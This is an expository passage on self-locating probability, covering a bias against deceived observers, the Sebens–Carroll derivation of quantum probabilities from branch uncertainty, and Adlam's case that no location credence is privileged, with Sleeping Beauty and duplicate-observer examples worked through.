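*Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, a draft by Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, examines what happens if one gives up indifference and assigns less prior probability to being someone whose experience is massively deceptive. With a discount factor of 0.1, for instance, a deceived person gets a tenth as much prior probability as an undeceived person in the same world. The motivation is that many arguments for trusting one's own experience don't extend to other people's. For example, you have to assume that you aren't deceived in order to inquire at all, but you can still inquire while believing that most of your duplicates are deceived.

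This bias protects ordinary expectations from Boltzmann brains but disrupts them elsewhere. Suppose your eyes are closed and you know that you will see a red wall when you open them. You give a 10% chance to the wall's being white under a trick red light. Nobody is deceived while their eyes are closed, so the discount doesn't apply yet. Once you see red, it does, and your credence in the trick falls to

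0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.011

although you have seen exactly what you knew you would see. This violates a principle called Reflection, by which your credence now should equal the average of the credences you expect to have later. It would also let you become more confident that the light is normal simply by opening your eyes. SIA violates Reflection in Sleeping Beauty too, but that case involves tampering with memory, and this one doesn't.

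A second example concerns a coin that nobody has tossed yet. Someone spends Monday in a green room and then dies, after which a fair coin decides who will exist on Tuesday. Heads produces a person in a white room under green light, who is deceived about its colour, while tails produces a person in a room that really is green. If one combines the bias with SSA, the Monday person in the heads world gets 10/11 of that world's probability, and the one in the tails world gets 1/2. A person who knows it is Monday should then expect heads with probability

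(1/2 × 10/11) / (1/2 × 10/11 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 20/31

or about 0.65. Dogramaci and colleagues can restore 1/2 by combining the bias with SIA, which gives each world some probability that one doesn't exist in it at all. That doesn't help with the red wall.

They also have no satisfactory definition of deception. They can't define a deceived person as someone whose rational beliefs are false, because the theory is supposed to determine which beliefs are rational. Nor can they count everyone under coloured light as deceived, because a person who has just switched on a red light would then have reason to believe that the white wall had turned red.

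### Location credences in a quantum universe

Physics might provide a better basis for self-locating credences than a general principle of indifference. In *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, Charles Sebens and Sean Carroll try to derive the quantum probabilities from uncertainty about which branch one is in. They assume that your credence in being one of several observers with identical experiences shouldn't depend on parts of the environment that don't affect those observers. Greaves instead interprets the branch weights as degrees of caring.

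One argument against simply counting branches relies on the premise that an observer's credence about a measurement result shouldn't change when nothing has happened to the observer or the detector. Suppose a measurement splits Alice into two branches of equal weight, "up" and "down", but she hasn't looked at the result. Bob then measures another particle on the other side of the laboratory, but only in the "up" branch, which splits that branch in two. There are now three branches, so counting them would lower Alice's credence in "down" from 1/2 to 1/3, although nothing has happened to her or her detector.

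To show that 1/2 is correct, Sebens and Carroll add a second display, which shows a heart in the "up" branch and a diamond in the "down" branch.

1. Imagine rewiring the second display so that the heart goes with "down". This changes nothing about Alice and the first display, so her credence in "down" must be the same before and after.
2. Rewiring also changes nothing about Alice and the second display considered on their own, since it still shows a heart in one branch and a diamond in the other, with equal weights. Her credence in the heart must therefore be the same before and after.
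3. The heart goes with "up" before the rewiring and with "down" after it, so her credences in "up" and "down" must be equal.

For branches with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the method divides the heavier branch into two with weights of 1/3 each and uses a similar argument with three displays. If one also assumes that it doesn't matter where or when a duplicate exists, the method gives Elga's equal credences for ordinary duplicates.

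When several instances share an input in a quantum universe, the resulting rule gives each instance the weight of its branch and divides by the total:

P(instance i) = w_i / Σ w_j

Someone who doesn't know which instance they are can find the probability of seeing "up" next by multiplying each instance's probability by the quantum probability that it will see "up", then adding the results. If a quantum measurement replaces Beauty's coin, all three awakenings have the same branch weight, so each has probability 1/3. If worlds A and B in the two-colour example were branches with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the probability of red would be 0.9/(0.9 + 9 × 0.1) = 0.5, as it is under SIA.

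The rule applies only to branches of a single universe. If A and B are rival theories about what exists, the rule doesn't determine how receiving X should affect the agent's credence in each. Sebens and Carroll consider their premise well motivated but not beyond doubt.

### Whether any location credence is privileged

*Against Self-Location* (Adlam 2024) denies that evidence or reason can favour any way of dividing credence among identical observers in one world. It distinguishes uncertainty about which of these observers one is from everyday uncertainty about where or when one is. If I wake without an alarm and wonder what time it is, I am asking how long a certain person slept. Each answer describes a different possible world, and facts about sleep make some answers more likely than others. But once Dr. Evil knows that there is one original and one duplicate, he may know every physical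 fact. No process placed him in one body rather than the other, so nothing makes either answer more likely.

For the same reason, Adlam rejects the usual defence of equal credences. Dividing die rolls into "one" and "not one" doesn't make each 50% likely. We find the right division by looking at how the die is made and thrown, but no comparable process determines which observer you are. Adlam makes the same objection to Sebens and Carroll, because their symmetries belong to the process that creates all the observers together, and that process doesn't put anyone in a particular branch.

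Bets don't supply the missing standard either. In one of Adlam's examples, experimenters make five copies of a sleeping person and feed them for a year in proportion to the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. When the copies wake, each must bet on its number. Betting on 1 produces the most winners, but someone who cares more about larger copies should have them all bet on 10. Each choice corresponds to a different set of credences, and Adlam concludes that in practice such credences only express how much one cares about each copy.

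Adlam's position still allows many beliefs about future input. Most scientific predictions concern how likely a system in one state is to be in another state later, and the laws governing the system can give that probability however many copies of it exist. Adlam also favours methods that first assign credences to possible worlds and only then divide each world's credence among its instances. In the two-colour example, this gives red 0.9, as counting by worlds does. If three of the nine instances in B saw green instead of blue, the credences in green and blue would have to add up to 0.1, but nothing would determine how to divide it between them.

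Beauty faces the same difficulty when she wonders whether she is about to hear "Monday". Her credence in heads is 1/2, and after heads she is certain to hear it. After tails, no way of dividing the other 1/2 between Monday and Tuesday is privileged, so her credence in hearing "Monday" could be anything from 1/2 to 1. If she divides it equally, she gets 3/4. By Bayes' rule, hearing "Monday" should then raise her credence in heads to 1/2 ÷ 3/4 = 2/3. But Adlam thinks the "double halfer" view is right, and on that view her credence in heads stays at 1/2 even after she learns the day. Beauty can then have a credence about what she will hear next, but she can't use it to update in the ordinary way once she hears it.
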